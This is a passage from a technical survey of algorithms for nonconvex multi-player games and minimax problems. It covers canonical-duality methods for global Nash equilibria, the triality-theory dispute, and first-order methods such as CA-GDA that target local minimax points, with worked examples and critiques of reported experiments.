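3. **Keep σ where Γ is convex in x.** The curvature of Γ in x is 2σ + 2, so σ must exceed −1. Chen and colleagues require the curvature to be at least some κ > 0. The global minimum has σ = 0, which is inside this region if κ is at most 2. The local minimum has σ = −2.17, which is outside it.

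4. **Solve the variational inequality for all variables together.** The algorithm lowers Γ in x and raises it in σ, and it keeps σ inside the region. In this example the only solution is x = 2, σ = 0.

5. **Check the duality relation.** The solution must satisfy σ = 2q. It does here, because q = 0 at x = 2.

If the check succeeds, a short argument proves global optimality. For every x,

F(2) = Γ(2, 0) ≤ Γ(x, 0) ≤ F(x).

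The first inequality holds because Γ(x, 0) is convex in x with zero slope at x = 2. The second holds because F(x) is the maximum of Γ(x, σ) over σ. In a game, each player has its own Γ and conjugate variables, and the same argument applies to each player while the others stay fixed. A point that passes the check for every player is therefore a global Nash equilibrium.

The extra variable also lets the algorithm leave a local minimum that is not global. At x = −1.71 the slope of F is zero, so gradient descent stays there. If the transformed method starts at the same x with σ = 0, the slope of Γ in x comes only from the separate position estimate, and one step of size 0.05 moves x to −1.34.

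Chen and colleagues give convergence rates for two classes of games. In what they call generalised monotone games, the squared distance to the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps. In potential games, a measure of the remaining gap, computed for a weighted average of the iterates, shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so making the gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many steps.

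### When the region is empty or the check fails

The method applies only if each player's loss is a convex function of expressions that are quadratic in that player's own strategy, and the curvature of these expressions must not depend on any player's strategy. The output of a general neural network is not quadratic in its weights. In a zero-sum game, the maximiser minimises the negative of the loss. If the loss is convex in the quadratic expressions, its negative is concave in them and must be rewritten before the method can start.

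The region for the conjugate variable can also be empty, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This happens with one of their example losses, which they associate with robust network training. The loss has the form log(1 + exp(q)), where q contains the term −x². Its slope with respect to q is always positive, so every allowed σ is positive. Multiplying σ by the negative curvature of q makes Γ curve downwards in x, so no allowed σ makes Γ convex. A penalty such as (λ₁/2)x₁² in the training experiment can supply the missing curvature, but only if λ₁ is large enough.

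The solution can fail the check even when the region is nonempty. Without the separate position estimate, the sensor's loss is (x² − 4)², with two global minima, at 2 and −2. The curvature of Γ in x is now 2σ, so the region contains only positive values of σ. The variational inequality has one solution, x = 0 with σ = κ/2, but the duality relation requires σ = −8 at x = 0. The solution therefore fails the check, as it should, because x = 0 is a local maximum of the loss.

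The same thing happens in a two-player game that Chen and colleagues use to illustrate how to compute the region. Both players have the loss ((x₁ − x₂)² − d)², so any feasible pair with (x₁ − x₂)² = d is a global equilibrium. But the transformed problem has solutions only where x₁ = x₂, which is the worst nearby choice for each player. The method misses the equilibria because they have σ = 0, which is just outside the region.

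Setting κ to zero would admit these equilibria, but it would not make them easy to find. In the one-player version, every x between −2 and 2 would then solve the variational inequality with σ = 0, but only the two endpoints would pass the check.

A further problem concerns convergence. The 2023 preprint states that the continuous-time version of the method converges whenever every player's region is nonempty. Its proof applies convexity in a player's own strategy to a comparison in which the other players' strategies change too. This step is invalid in general, and a three-player game shows that the theorem is false as stated. Let each player choose a number between −1 and 1, and let the losses be

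exp(x₁² + 5x₁x₂), exp(x₂² + 5x₂x₃), exp(x₃² + 5x₃x₁).

The only global equilibrium is (0, 0, 0). It passes the check with σ = 1 for every player, and the regions are nonempty for small κ. But the linearised dynamics there have eigenvalues 0.5 ± 4.33i, so they spiral outwards from nearly every nearby starting point. As in some linear-quadratic games, the interaction between the players outweighs each player's own curvature.

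The proof step is valid if the transformed field is monotone in all the variables jointly. The flaw does not affect the check, so any solution that passes it is still a global equilibrium.

### Ten sensors on a ring

The second experiment used ten sensors in a square with sides of length 12. Each sensor had two neighbours on a ring, and its loss was

Σ (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − dᵢⱼ)² + ‖Dᵢxᵢ − eᵢ‖²,

where the sum runs over the neighbours j. Chen and colleagues drew the distance parameters dᵢⱼ from between 5 and 10 and generated Dᵢ and eᵢ at random. The last term acts as a separate estimate of the sensor's position. It can also provide the curvature that the pure distance loss lacks at a perfect fit.

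The comparison methods were projected gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent, a penalty method and a gradient-proximal method, and did not include OMD or EG. Chen and colleagues used three random starts, labelled by the first coordinate of the first sensor, and measured the error relative to the true positions.

| Start | New method, 50 iterations | Other methods, 50 iterations | New method, 200 iterations | Other methods, 200 iterations |
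|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.301 | 0.117 to 0.251 | 0.0021 | 0.034 to 0.057 |
| −3 | 3.36 | 4.85 to 8.85 | 0.0379 | 3.85 to 7.27 |
| −0.1 | 0.598 | 5.13 to 6.69 | 0.0028 | 4.49 to 6.15 |

All five methods did well from the first starting point, which was near the global equilibrium, though the new method was the least accurate after 50 iterations. From the other two starting points, only the new method came close to the true positions within 200 iterations.

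In the table's runs from the starting point −3, the errors of all four other methods were still falling between iterations 50 and 200. The error of projected gradient descent, for example, fell from 8.85 to 7.27. Some of these runs may therefore have been slow rather than stuck at a wrong stationary point, and telling the difference would require longer runs.

The printed error formula also does not match the table. It divides the square root of the summed squared distances by the number of sensors, so it cannot exceed about 5.4 for positions inside the square. The table contains larger values, which would be possible if it instead reports the average distance per sensor.

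Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) published a journal version, *Approaching the Global Nash Equilibrium of Non-Convex Multi-Player Games*, with the same rates and applications and a link to their code. Two conference papers extended the approach. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how to identify the global equilibrium when some sensors, called anchors, have known positions, in *Non-convex potential games for finding global solutions to sensor network localization*. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) allowed constraints that link the players' choices, in *Continuous-time damping-based mirror descent*.

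### The dispute over canonical duality

The transformation comes from canonical duality theory, which David Gao developed for nonconvex problems in mechanics and optimisation. Other mathematicians have shown that several of the theory's published theorems are false. The dispute matters because the method relies on one part of the theory.

The theory's main result, the triality theorem, classifies stationary points of Γ by the curvature of Γ in x. According to the theorem, if the curvature is positive, x is a global minimum of the original loss. If it is negative, x and σ are supposed to be either both local minima of their respective problems, which Gao and his co-authors call double-min duality, or both local maxima, which they call double-max duality.

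Voisei and Zălinescu (2011) gave counterexamples to a result by Gao and R. W. Ogden about global minimisers and local extrema in a model of phase transitions. Zălinescu (2018) reviewed the wider literature in *On unconstrained optimization problems solved using CDT and triality theory* and concluded that practically all results called triality theorems up to 2010 were false.

In one of his examples, the loss is x − x²/2 for a single variable x between −1 and 1. Γ has a stationary point at x = 1, σ = 0, where its curvature in x is −1. The loss has its global maximum at x = 1, and the dual function, ½[1/(1 − σ) − σ], has its minimum over 0 ≤ σ < 1 at σ = 0. This combination of a maximum and a minimum fits neither the double-min nor the double-max claim.

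Gao's side replied that the errors were narrower than the critics claimed and already known. *On the Triality Theory for a Quartic Polynomial Optimization Problem* (2011) defended the positive-curvature and double-max results for its class of problems, but accepted that double-min duality needs extra conditions when x and σ have different numbers of components. *Canonical Duality-Triality Theory* (2014) accepted that some of the counterexamples were correct, but said that Gao had noted in 2003 that extra conditions were needed. *On Unified Modeling, Canonical Duality-Triality Theory, Challenges and Breakthrough in Optimization* (2016) objected that some counterexamples used zero or linear operators, which the theory excludes.

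Zălinescu answered that papers from 2003 to 2011 still stated the theorem without those conditions. He also proved the parts of the theorem that hold. A stationary point gives a global minimum if Γ has non-negative curvature in x there, and the minimum is unique if the curvature is strictly positive. His proof uses the same chain of inequalities as the sensor example and needs weaker assumptions than a corresponding theorem by Gao and Wu.

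The method of Chen and colleagues uses only this positive-curvature case, so the counterexamples to the double-min and double-max claims do not undermine its check. But errors have continued to appear in applications of the theory, so each new application needs its own proof. *On "two important theorems" in canonical duality theory* (Zălinescu, 2018) gives counterexamples to two theorems about quadratic problems from a 2017 book that Chen and colleagues cite for the theory.

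### Different methods can choose different equilibria

In the robust-training game, the three gradient methods ended at the same point from each of the four starts. In other games, they can reach different local equilibria from one start. Consider

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy/2 − y²/2.

The game has strict local Nash equilibria at (0.87, 0.43) and (−0.87, −0.43), and a saddle of the gradient dynamics at the origin. Neither equilibrium is global. At the first, for example, the minimiser could lower f from −0.14 to about −0.57 by jumping to x = −1.1.

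From (1, 3) with step size 0.5, GDA converges to (−0.87, −0.43), while EG and OGDA converge to (0.87, 0.43). The first GDA step leads to (0.25, 1.75) and the first EG step to (0.68, 2.19), which lie on opposite sides of the boundary between the basins. With small enough steps, all three methods follow the same differential equation and end at (−0.87, −0.43).

Symplectic gradient adjustment can choose a different equilibrium even when its steps are very small. In the notation used here, its update is

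zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + a[V(zₜ) + τS V(zₜ)], with S = ½(J − Jᵀ).

The matrix S is the part of the Jacobian that only rotates errors, and τ sets the strength of the correction. EG adds approximately aJV(zₜ) inside the brackets, so its correction disappears as the step size a shrinks. Because τ does not depend on a, the adjusted method follows a different differential equation from GDA. With τ = 0.5, it converges from (1, 3) to (0.87, 0.43) for all small step sizes.

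The exact adjustment requires mixed second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for neural networks. Vater and colleagues approximate them with simple updates based on successive gradients. On a small neural-network task, their low-rank version reached similar losses to the exact method in less computing time.

The losses x²/2 + xy and y²/2 − xy, whose only equilibrium is the origin, illustrate the benefit of the adjustment. With step size 1, gradient descent from (1, 1) cycles forever through the four corners (±1, ±1). The adjusted method with τ = 0.5 converges, because each step multiplies the distance from the origin by about 0.71. In a game with one equilibrium, the adjustment changes only whether and how fast the method converges. In a game with several, it can also change which equilibrium the method reaches. A method with a lower final loss may therefore have reached a different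 equilibrium, and need not be better at finding equilibria.

### Global equilibria with lower payoffs

Independent learners can also settle on one global Nash equilibrium even when another would be better for every player. Chen and colleagues' check would not detect this, because it tests only whether a player could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares game theory with reinforcement learning and examines where the correspondence fails. In one such failure, noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which is the safer choice against an unpredictable partner, even if another equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff.

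The Stag Hunt can illustrate how noise produces this result. Each player gets a payoff of 5 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. In log-linear learning, a standard model of noisy play, one randomly chosen player at a time revises its action, picking each action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/T), where T is the noise level.

A hunter loses 2 by switching to stag when the partner hunts hare, but only 1 by switching to hare when the partner hunts stag. Mistakes therefore lead away from the stag equilibrium more easily than from the hare equilibrium. In the long run, the probability of each outcome is proportional to exp(2/T) for both hunting hare, exp(1/T) for both hunting stag and 1 for each mismatch.

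At T = 0.5, the players both hunt hare 85% of the time and both hunt stag 12% of the time. At T = 0.25, the shares are 98% and 2%. With persistent noise, the starting point eventually stops mattering, unlike in replicator dynamics. But the players spend most of their time at the equilibrium with the lower payoff, and they may take a long time to leave the stag equilibrium if the noise is low.

Coordination can fail even when all players receive the same payoff. A central planner could treat such a game as a single decision problem and choose the best combination of actions. Garrido-Merchán points out that this keeps the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several equally good combinations each independent player will aim for. For example, two people who each earn 1 if they choose the same side of a corridor may choose opposite sides and earn nothing.

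Games between teams require coordination within each team as well as an equilibrium between the teams. In *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-team game in which self-play, a common way of training competing agents against each other, fails with high probability to converge to a global equilibrium. An alternative framework, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly trains best responses to earlier policies instead of training only against current opponents.

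## 2023 to 2026: the search for a first-order method that reaches only local minimax points

A method can be guaranteed to reach a global equilibrium only when the game has special structure. A more modest goal is a method that, in general smooth zero-sum games, converges only to local minimax points, which are the local solutions when the minimiser moves first. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) asked in *Open Problem* whether any first-order method (one that uses only values and gradients of f) can do this.

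For a single loss, gradient descent comes close to reaching only local minima, because from almost every start it avoids stationary points where the loss curves downwards in some direction. Chae, Kim and Kim knew of no equivalent method for games. One practical reason they gave for wanting one is that, according to Ian Goodfellow, mode collapse in GANs can occur when training finds a solution of the game in which the wrong player moves first.

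Until then, the best method was GDA with a much larger step for the maximiser. It converges to strict local minimax points, but the theory assumes that f_yy, the matrix of second derivatives in y, is invertible. This means the maximiser's payoff must curve in every direction, whereas large neural networks usually have many flat directions.

The game xy violates the assumption because f_yy is zero. Let the maximiser's step size be a and the minimiser's a/τ. The eigenvalues at the origin are ±i/√τ, so GDA's multipliers have squared modulus 1 + a²/τ, which exceeds 1 for every τ. GDA therefore doesn't converge to the origin, the game's only solution, at any timescale separation.

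### Two methods that follow a ridge

Two methods offer stronger guarantees than GDA, but they use second derivatives and so do not answer the question. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, proposed follow-the-ridge. The ridge is the set of points where y is the maximiser's best nearby reply to x. When the minimiser steps, the best reply shifts, and the method moves y by the same amount:

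x′ = x − a ∂f/∂x
y′ = y + b ∂f/∂y + a f_yy⁻¹ f_yx ∂f/∂x,

where b is the maximiser's step size and f_yx is the matrix of mixed second derivatives.

One of their examples is f(x, y) = −3x² + 4xy − y². The best reply is y = 2x, which leaves a worst-case loss of x², so the origin is the solution. From the point (1, 2), which is on the ridge, GDA with a step of 0.1 moves to (0.8, 2) and leaves the ridge. Follow-the-ridge moves to (0.8, 1.6), which is closer to the solution and still on the ridge. With equal steps for both players, both eigenvalues at the origin are 2 for GDA, which moves away, and −2 for follow-the-ridge, which converges. In the game 3x² + 4xy + y², the origin is a local minimum in y, the maximiser's variable. The signs are then reversed, so GDA converges to the origin and follow-the-ridge leaves it.

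Wang and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes, only local minimax points strictly attract follow-the-ridge. Every local minimax point is also at least stable under their linear test. But the method must solve a linear system in f_yy at each step, is undefined in games such as xy where f_yy has no inverse, and has a guarantee only when it starts near a solution.

*STay-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) removed the restriction on starting points for games played on a cube. Its method always starts at the corner where every coordinate has its lowest value, then tries to satisfy the coordinates one at a time. A coordinate is satisfied if its component of the field V is zero, or if it is at the edge of the cube and V pushes it outwards. While the method moves the second coordinate, it adjusts the first so that the first stays satisfied, and this adjustment requires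 second derivatives. If the path hits an edge before the second coordinate is satisfied, the method returns to the first and continues from there.

Daskalakis and colleagues used a counting argument to show that the path ends, because no quantity improves steadily along it. The path can switch coordinates at only finitely many points, and under their regularity assumptions each of these points has at most one predecessor and one successor. The starting corner has no predecessor. The path cannot return to a point it has already visited, since that point would then have two predecessors. It must therefore end at a point where every coordinate is satisfied.

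This is the same structure as the line-following problem that defines PPAD, and the path can be very long. The theorem's bound on the running time is not polynomial in the number of dimensions.

The path ends at a stationary point, which need not be a local Nash equilibrium or a local minimax point. In one of the two test games, the method reached the origin while GDA and extragradient (EG) circled it. Near the origin, with the maximiser fixed at zero, the minimiser's loss is about −5x², so the minimiser is at a local maximum of its own loss. The origin is still a local minimax point, but the theorem does not guarantee this. In the second game, follow-the-ridge reached the equilibrium only from nearby starts and otherwise ended in a corner that is not an equilibrium.

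### Extragradient with separated steps

Extragradient spirals inwards in the game xy, even when the minimiser's step is a/τ. Chae and colleagues used this to extend the theory to points where f_yy is singular. They began with a sharper second-order test.

Suppose the maximiser's payoff is flat to second order in some direction. If a small move by the minimiser gives the payoff a slope in that direction, the maximiser can respond by moving in that direction and recover what it lost. The refined test therefore covers only the minimiser's other moves, which create no such slope. It requires that f_yy has no positive eigenvalue and that the Schur complement, computed with a generalised inverse of f_yy, is non-negative for those moves. Chae and colleagues call the matrix in the second condition the restricted Schur complement.

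For large τ, the eigenvalues at a stationary point fall into groups. Those for the maximiser's curved directions approach the eigenvalues of f_yy. Those for the minimiser's remaining directions approach the eigenvalues of the restricted Schur complement, divided by −τ. The maximiser's flat directions that interact with x add pairs close to ±iσ/√τ, where σ measures the strength of the interaction. These pairs produce almost pure rotation, which EG can turn into an inward spiral but GDA cannot.

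The rotation can also have a small outward component, and then EG needs a large enough step. The game f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy shows the difficulty. If the minimiser moves to x, the reply y = x/2 restores the value 0, so the origin is a local minimax point. For large τ, the squared modulus of EG's multiplier there is approximately

1 + (2a − 4a²)/τ,

which is below 1 only if a exceeds ½. The theorem of Chae and colleagues requires a < 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. In this game 1/L is about 0.31, so EG moves away from the solution at every step size the theorem allows.

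In 2023, Chae and colleagues questioned whether this point should count as a solution, using a family of games that includes this one. If y must lie between −1 and 1, the minimiser can choose x = 3 and keep the payoff to at most −9 + 6 = −3, which is better than the 0 at the origin. They suggested a stricter definition that lets the maximiser reply only in directions where its payoff curves. Under that definition, the origin of −x² + 2xy would no longer count, but the origin of xy still would.

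*Double-Step Alternating Extragradient with Increasing Timescale Separation for Finding Local Minimax Points* (Kim and Kim, 2024) keeps the original definition of a local minimax point but changes the method. The two players update in turn, which stabilises some solutions that two-timescale EG moves away from. The timescale ratio τ also grows without limit during the run, so users don't need to know the required ratio in advance.

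Both extragradient methods have global guarantees only under strong conditions. Chae and colleagues assume a Minty solution, which is a point that the field never points away from, and further technical conditions. Kim and Kim assume a property that implies such a solution exists. Without such conditions, the theory is local, and the limits are known only to pass the second-order test.

### A wrong point that passes the second-order test

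For a single loss, a stationary point that passes the second-order test is always a local minimum if its Hessian is invertible. The same is not true of games, as a test problem from Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, shows:

f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + p(y), with p(y) = 0.02(1 − cos 10y)².

Near zero, p(y) is approximately 50y⁴, so the maximiser's payoff has zero slope and zero curvature at the origin. But any small move in y raises the payoff, so the origin is not a local minimax point.

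The linear approximation omits the quartic term. The Jacobian J of the field has rows (−1, −1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are −½ ± i√3/2. Their real part is negative, so the origin attracts GDA, EG and OGDA when the steps are small. A larger step for the maximiser does not change this, because the real part becomes −1/(2τ), which is still negative. The refined test does not exclude the point either. It allows f_yy to be zero, as it is here, and every move in x gives the payoff a slope in y, so no moves remain to be checked. The full Hessian of f is invertible, with determinant −1.

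The game has two local minimax points, at about (−0.277, 0.277) and (0.277, −0.277). Both are strict local Nash equilibria, so gradient methods with small steps converge to them from nearby. A first-order method that reaches only local minimax points must also leave the origin, which requires more information than the gradients near the origin provide.

### Gradient steps with a delayed copy of y

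Hu and Simchi-Levi partially answered the open problem with comparison-augmented gradient descent-ascent (CA-GDA). The method applies to calm local minimax points, which Ma, Yao, Ye and Zhang introduced in 2025. At a calm point, the maximiser can keep the function from falling below its value there by moving at most a fixed multiple of the distance the minimiser moves. The origin of −x² + 2xy is calm because the maximiser can respond to a move x with y = x/2. The origin of −x² + xy³ is a local minimax point but isn't calm, because the maximiser has to move by 0.1 when the minimiser moves by only 0.001.

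The first part of the method is a gradient step with an auxiliary variable v, a delayed copy of y:

x′ = x − (a/τ) ∂f/∂x
ỹ = y + a [∂f/∂y − s(y − v)]
v′ = v + (as/τ)(y − v).

Here a = 1/(4L), s sets the strength of the pull towards v, and ỹ is a provisional choice for the maximiser. At a fixed point, v equals y and the pull vanishes, so the fixed points of this step are the stationary points of f.

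In the game xy, the copy makes play converge to the origin without a look-ahead step. When τ is large, y changes much faster than x and v, and it settles near v + x/s. The minimiser moves in the direction −y, which is then about −v − x/s, and the −x/s term pulls x towards zero. In the game −x² + 2xy, y settles near v + 2x/s and the minimiser moves in the direction (2 − 4/s)x − 2v. The coefficient of x is negative when s is below 2, so a weak pull towards v, combined with a large τ, stabilises a solution that two-timescale EG moves away from.

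### Comparisons that detect a better reply

The gradient step alone still converges to the false solution at the origin of x²/2 + xy + p(y). CA-GDA therefore adds a random test. It draws U uniformly from the unit ball, forms the alternative ŷ = ỹ + ℓU, where ℓ is a fixed sampling radius, and replaces ỹ with ŷ only if

f(x′, ŷ) − f(x′, ỹ) > ℓ √(Lℓ(‖V‖ + s‖y − v‖)).

The right side is a margin that shrinks to zero as the players' strategies stop changing. The comparison uses two values of f and no additional gradient, so the method is still first-order.

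Near the false solution, the possible gain from a jump stays fixed while the margin shrinks. With the values Hu and Simchi-Levi used in their experiment, L = 9 and ℓ = 1/16, the largest possible jump raises p by about 0.0007, which exceeds the margin once ‖V‖ + s‖y − v‖ falls below about 0.0002. After such a jump, the slope of p pushes y further from zero with strength 0.044, while the pull back towards v has strength 0.035, so the maximiser keeps moving away.

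Near a true solution, the margin must block jumps that gain very little. In the game xy, a jump gains at most about ℓ|x|. The margin is at least ℓ√(Lℓ|x|), which is larger than that gain whenever |x| is below Lℓ, so the method rejects every jump close to the origin.

Hu and Simchi-Levi checked this in the game xy with 30 starts and 2,000 iterations. CA-GDA accepted no jumps with the margin and approached the origin. When the margin was set to zero, it accepted about half of the jumps, a median of 1,005.5 per run, and stayed away from the origin.

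### Restarts and the two theorems

The right values of s, τ and ℓ depend on the solution, which is unknown in advance. CA-GDA therefore runs a series of trials, each with a scale γ that fixes all three: s = Lγ, τ = 1/γ² and ℓ = γ. The first trial uses γ = ½, and each new trial halves γ.

A trial begins at the current point plus a small random displacement and continues only while its steps shrink fast enough. Step n, counting from zero, can be at most α²(1 − α)ⁿ long, where α is the cube root of (‖V‖ + s‖y − v‖)/L at the trial's starting point, capped at ½. These bounds add up to α, so a trial that never exceeds them converges, and Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that its limit is stationary. If a step exceeds its bound, the method discards it and starts the next trial.

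The method starts 1/α trials, rounded up, near the current point, using the value of α for the original start. If all of them fail, it draws new starting points from a normal distribution centred on the original start, with variance 1 in each coordinate. It also draws the scale γ at random, choosing γ = 2⁻ᵐ with probability 2⁻ᵐ.

Both theorems assume that f is twice continuously differentiable and that its Hessian has norm at most L everywhere. The local theorem covers every calm local minimax point where the full Hessian is invertible, even if f_yy is not. If CA-GDA starts close enough to such a point, it either stops exactly there or converges to it after a bounded number of restarts, whatever the random draws. In the final trial, the error after n steps is at most α(1 − α)ⁿ.

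The global theorem also assumes that every stationary point of f has an invertible Hessian and that at least one calm local minimax point exists. Under these assumptions, CA-GDA started from any point with a nonzero gradient restarts only finitely often and converges to a calm local minimax point with probability 1.

The proof rules out the other stationary points in two ways. If y is not a local maximum of the maximiser's payoff, random comparisons keep yielding gains above the shrinking margin, so the iterates cannot settle there. If y is a local maximum but the point is not a calm local minimax point, the gradient step has a real multiplier above 1. The starts that lead to the point then have measure zero, so the random displacement at the beginning of each trial avoids them with probability 1. Each random restart has the same positive chance of landing close enough to a solution with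 a suitable scale, so one eventually succeeds.

### Thirty starts near the trap

Hu and Simchi-Levi compared CA-GDA with both extragradient methods on x²/2 + xy + p(y) and on a game with two variables per player,

−x₁²/2 + x₁y₁ − p(y₁) + x₂²/2 + x₂y₂ + p(y₂).

The second pair of variables repeats the first game. In the first pair, the solution is the origin, where the maximiser's curvature is zero, as in −x² + 2xy.

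For each game, they ran every method for 300,000 iterations from the same 30 starting points, which lay 0.00014 from the origin in the smaller game and 0.0002 in the larger one. CA-GDA used the fixed scale γ = 1/16, so τ was 256. Two-timescale EG used τ = 20 in the smaller game and 200 in the larger one. The ratio in the alternating method grew from 1 to about 309. They reported median distances to the solutions and plotted representative paths.

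| Method | One variable per player | Two variables per player |
|---|---|---|
| CA-GDA | Approached a solution | Approached a solution |
| Two-timescale EG | Approached the origin | First pair oscillated, second pair approached the origin |
| Alternating EG with growing τ | Approached the origin | First pair oscillated, second pair approached the origin |
| CA-GDA without comparisons | Approached the origin | Approached the origin |

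The last row shows that the comparisons, not the auxiliary variable, moved CA-GDA away from the false solution. The auxiliary variable matters for the first pair in the larger game. For large τ, two-timescale EG is stable there only with a step size above about 1, and the experiment used 1/36. CA-GDA needs s below 1, and the experiment used 9/16.

The eigenvalues predict these failures of two-timescale EG, and the runs were deliberately started close to the trap. They therefore demonstrate a mechanism of failure but do not measure how often EG fails from ordinary starts. In the smaller game, EG would converge to either solution if started nearby.

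The runs also omitted the restart procedure that both theorems rely on. With that procedure, α would be below 0.03 at these starting points in the smaller game, so the first trial could move play by only about 0.03, while the nearest solution is 0.39 away. A jump of length 1/16 would exceed the step limit and end the trial. So the full algorithm would use the comparison mainly to reject the false solution, and it might need a random restart to find a true one.

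### What the global guarantee leaves out

Random restarts become very inefficient as the number of variables grows. CA-GDA draws starting values for x, y and v, so for a game with ten variables per player it draws a point in 30 dimensions. The chance that this point lands within 0.5 of any given point is at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The local theorem guarantees convergence from a region of unknown size, which could be smaller or larger than a ball of radius 0.5. Hu and Simchi-Levi leave a bound on the total number of gradient evaluations or comparisons to future work.

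The assumption that Hessians are invertible excludes games in which solutions form a continuous set. Chae and colleagues give an example equivalent to x₁²/2 + x₂y₂ − (y₁ − y₃)²/2, where the maximiser can raise y₁ and y₃ by the same amount without changing its payoff. The solutions form a line, and the full Hessian is singular at every point on it. Two-timescale EG can reach this line because the game has Minty solutions, but the theorems for CA-GDA do not cover it. Large neural networks commonly have such continuous sets of solutions, which was one reason for studying points with a singular f_yy.

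The solutions that CA-GDA reaches are also only local. In x²/2 + xy + p(y), the maximiser's payoff at the solution with x = −0.277 is about 0.04, but it could get about 2.8 by jumping to y = −10, and more by jumping farther. The global solution has x = 0, where the maximiser's best replies include y = ±0.314. The slope in x is not zero at any of these global solution points, so no method that converges only to stationary points can find them.

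### Two methods with other targets

Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, accepted any stationary point and obtained a bound on the running time. They turn the game into a minimisation problem by adding a penalty to f:

P(x, y) = f(x, y) + ρ G(x, y),
G(x, y) = max over w of [f(x, w) − (k/2)‖w − y‖²] − f(x, y).

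With k > L, the maximisation over w is strongly concave, so it is easy to solve. G is the most the maximiser can gain by moving from y to w, after subtracting a penalty for distance. It is zero exactly where the gradient of f in y is zero. Gradient descent on P with small enough steps lowers P until its gradient is close to zero, so the method cannot cycle.

If the weight ρ is large enough, a small gradient of P implies a small gradient of f under two conditions. First, the region where P is below its permitted starting level must be bounded. Second, near points where the slope in y is zero, that slope must change at a rate of at least some positive constant as y moves towards w, which holds if f_yy is invertible at every such point in the region. The method then finds a point where the gradient has length at most η, using on the order of 1/η² gradient evaluations, up to a logarithmic factor.

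The conditions do not require y to be a maximum. In one example, based on regression with labels chosen by an adversary, the origin is stationary and the objective is 0 there, but the maximiser could raise it to 12.5.

Their first experiment used the game

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + x(y₁ + 2y₂) + y₁²/2 − y₂²/2,

whose only stationary point is the origin. The penalty method reached it to within a gradient of 10⁻⁶ after 1,120 updates and 14,586 gradient evaluations. GDA with three choices of step sizes diverged, as did gradient descent on f in all variables. In a version with 30 variables, the penalty method needed 654 updates and 9,910 evaluations. But the maximiser could raise its payoff at the origin by any small change in y₁, so Dong and colleagues count as success a limit that CA-GDA aims to avoid.

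Dixit, Upadrashta and Cloninger (2026), in *Riemannian ascent—descent for nonconvex nonconcave minimax landscapes*, aimed for a stronger local solution but restricted the starting points. At their basin saddle points, the maximiser cannot gain by moving anywhere within a given region, and the minimiser cannot gain by moving to any point within a fixed distance δ of its valley. The valley is a connected set of local minima, so it may be a curve or a surface, which CA-GDA's global theorem does not allow. Every basin saddle point is a local Nash equilibrium.

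The payoff must be strongly concave in y within the region. Around each valley, the loss must satisfy a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in x that also allows other powers of the slope. Different valleys and other critical sets must be at least 2δ apart, and a valley may move only a limited distance as y changes.

Dixit and colleagues' method takes one ascent step in y and then several descent steps in x. The extra descent steps keep the minimiser inside its valley as the valley moves. They proved that the method converges to a basin saddle point if it starts close enough to a valley. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round with the usual power in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and more slowly with the others. They applied the theory to distributionally robust optimisation, in which a model trains against the worst data distribution near a reference distribution. In their application,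 y describes a normal distribution, so the maximiser moves on a curved space of covariance matrices.

The starting point still determines which valley the method reaches. In 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² − y², the point (−1, 0) in the shallow valley satisfies the definition with δ = 0.5, so a method that starts close to it ends there instead of at the global equilibrium (2, 0).
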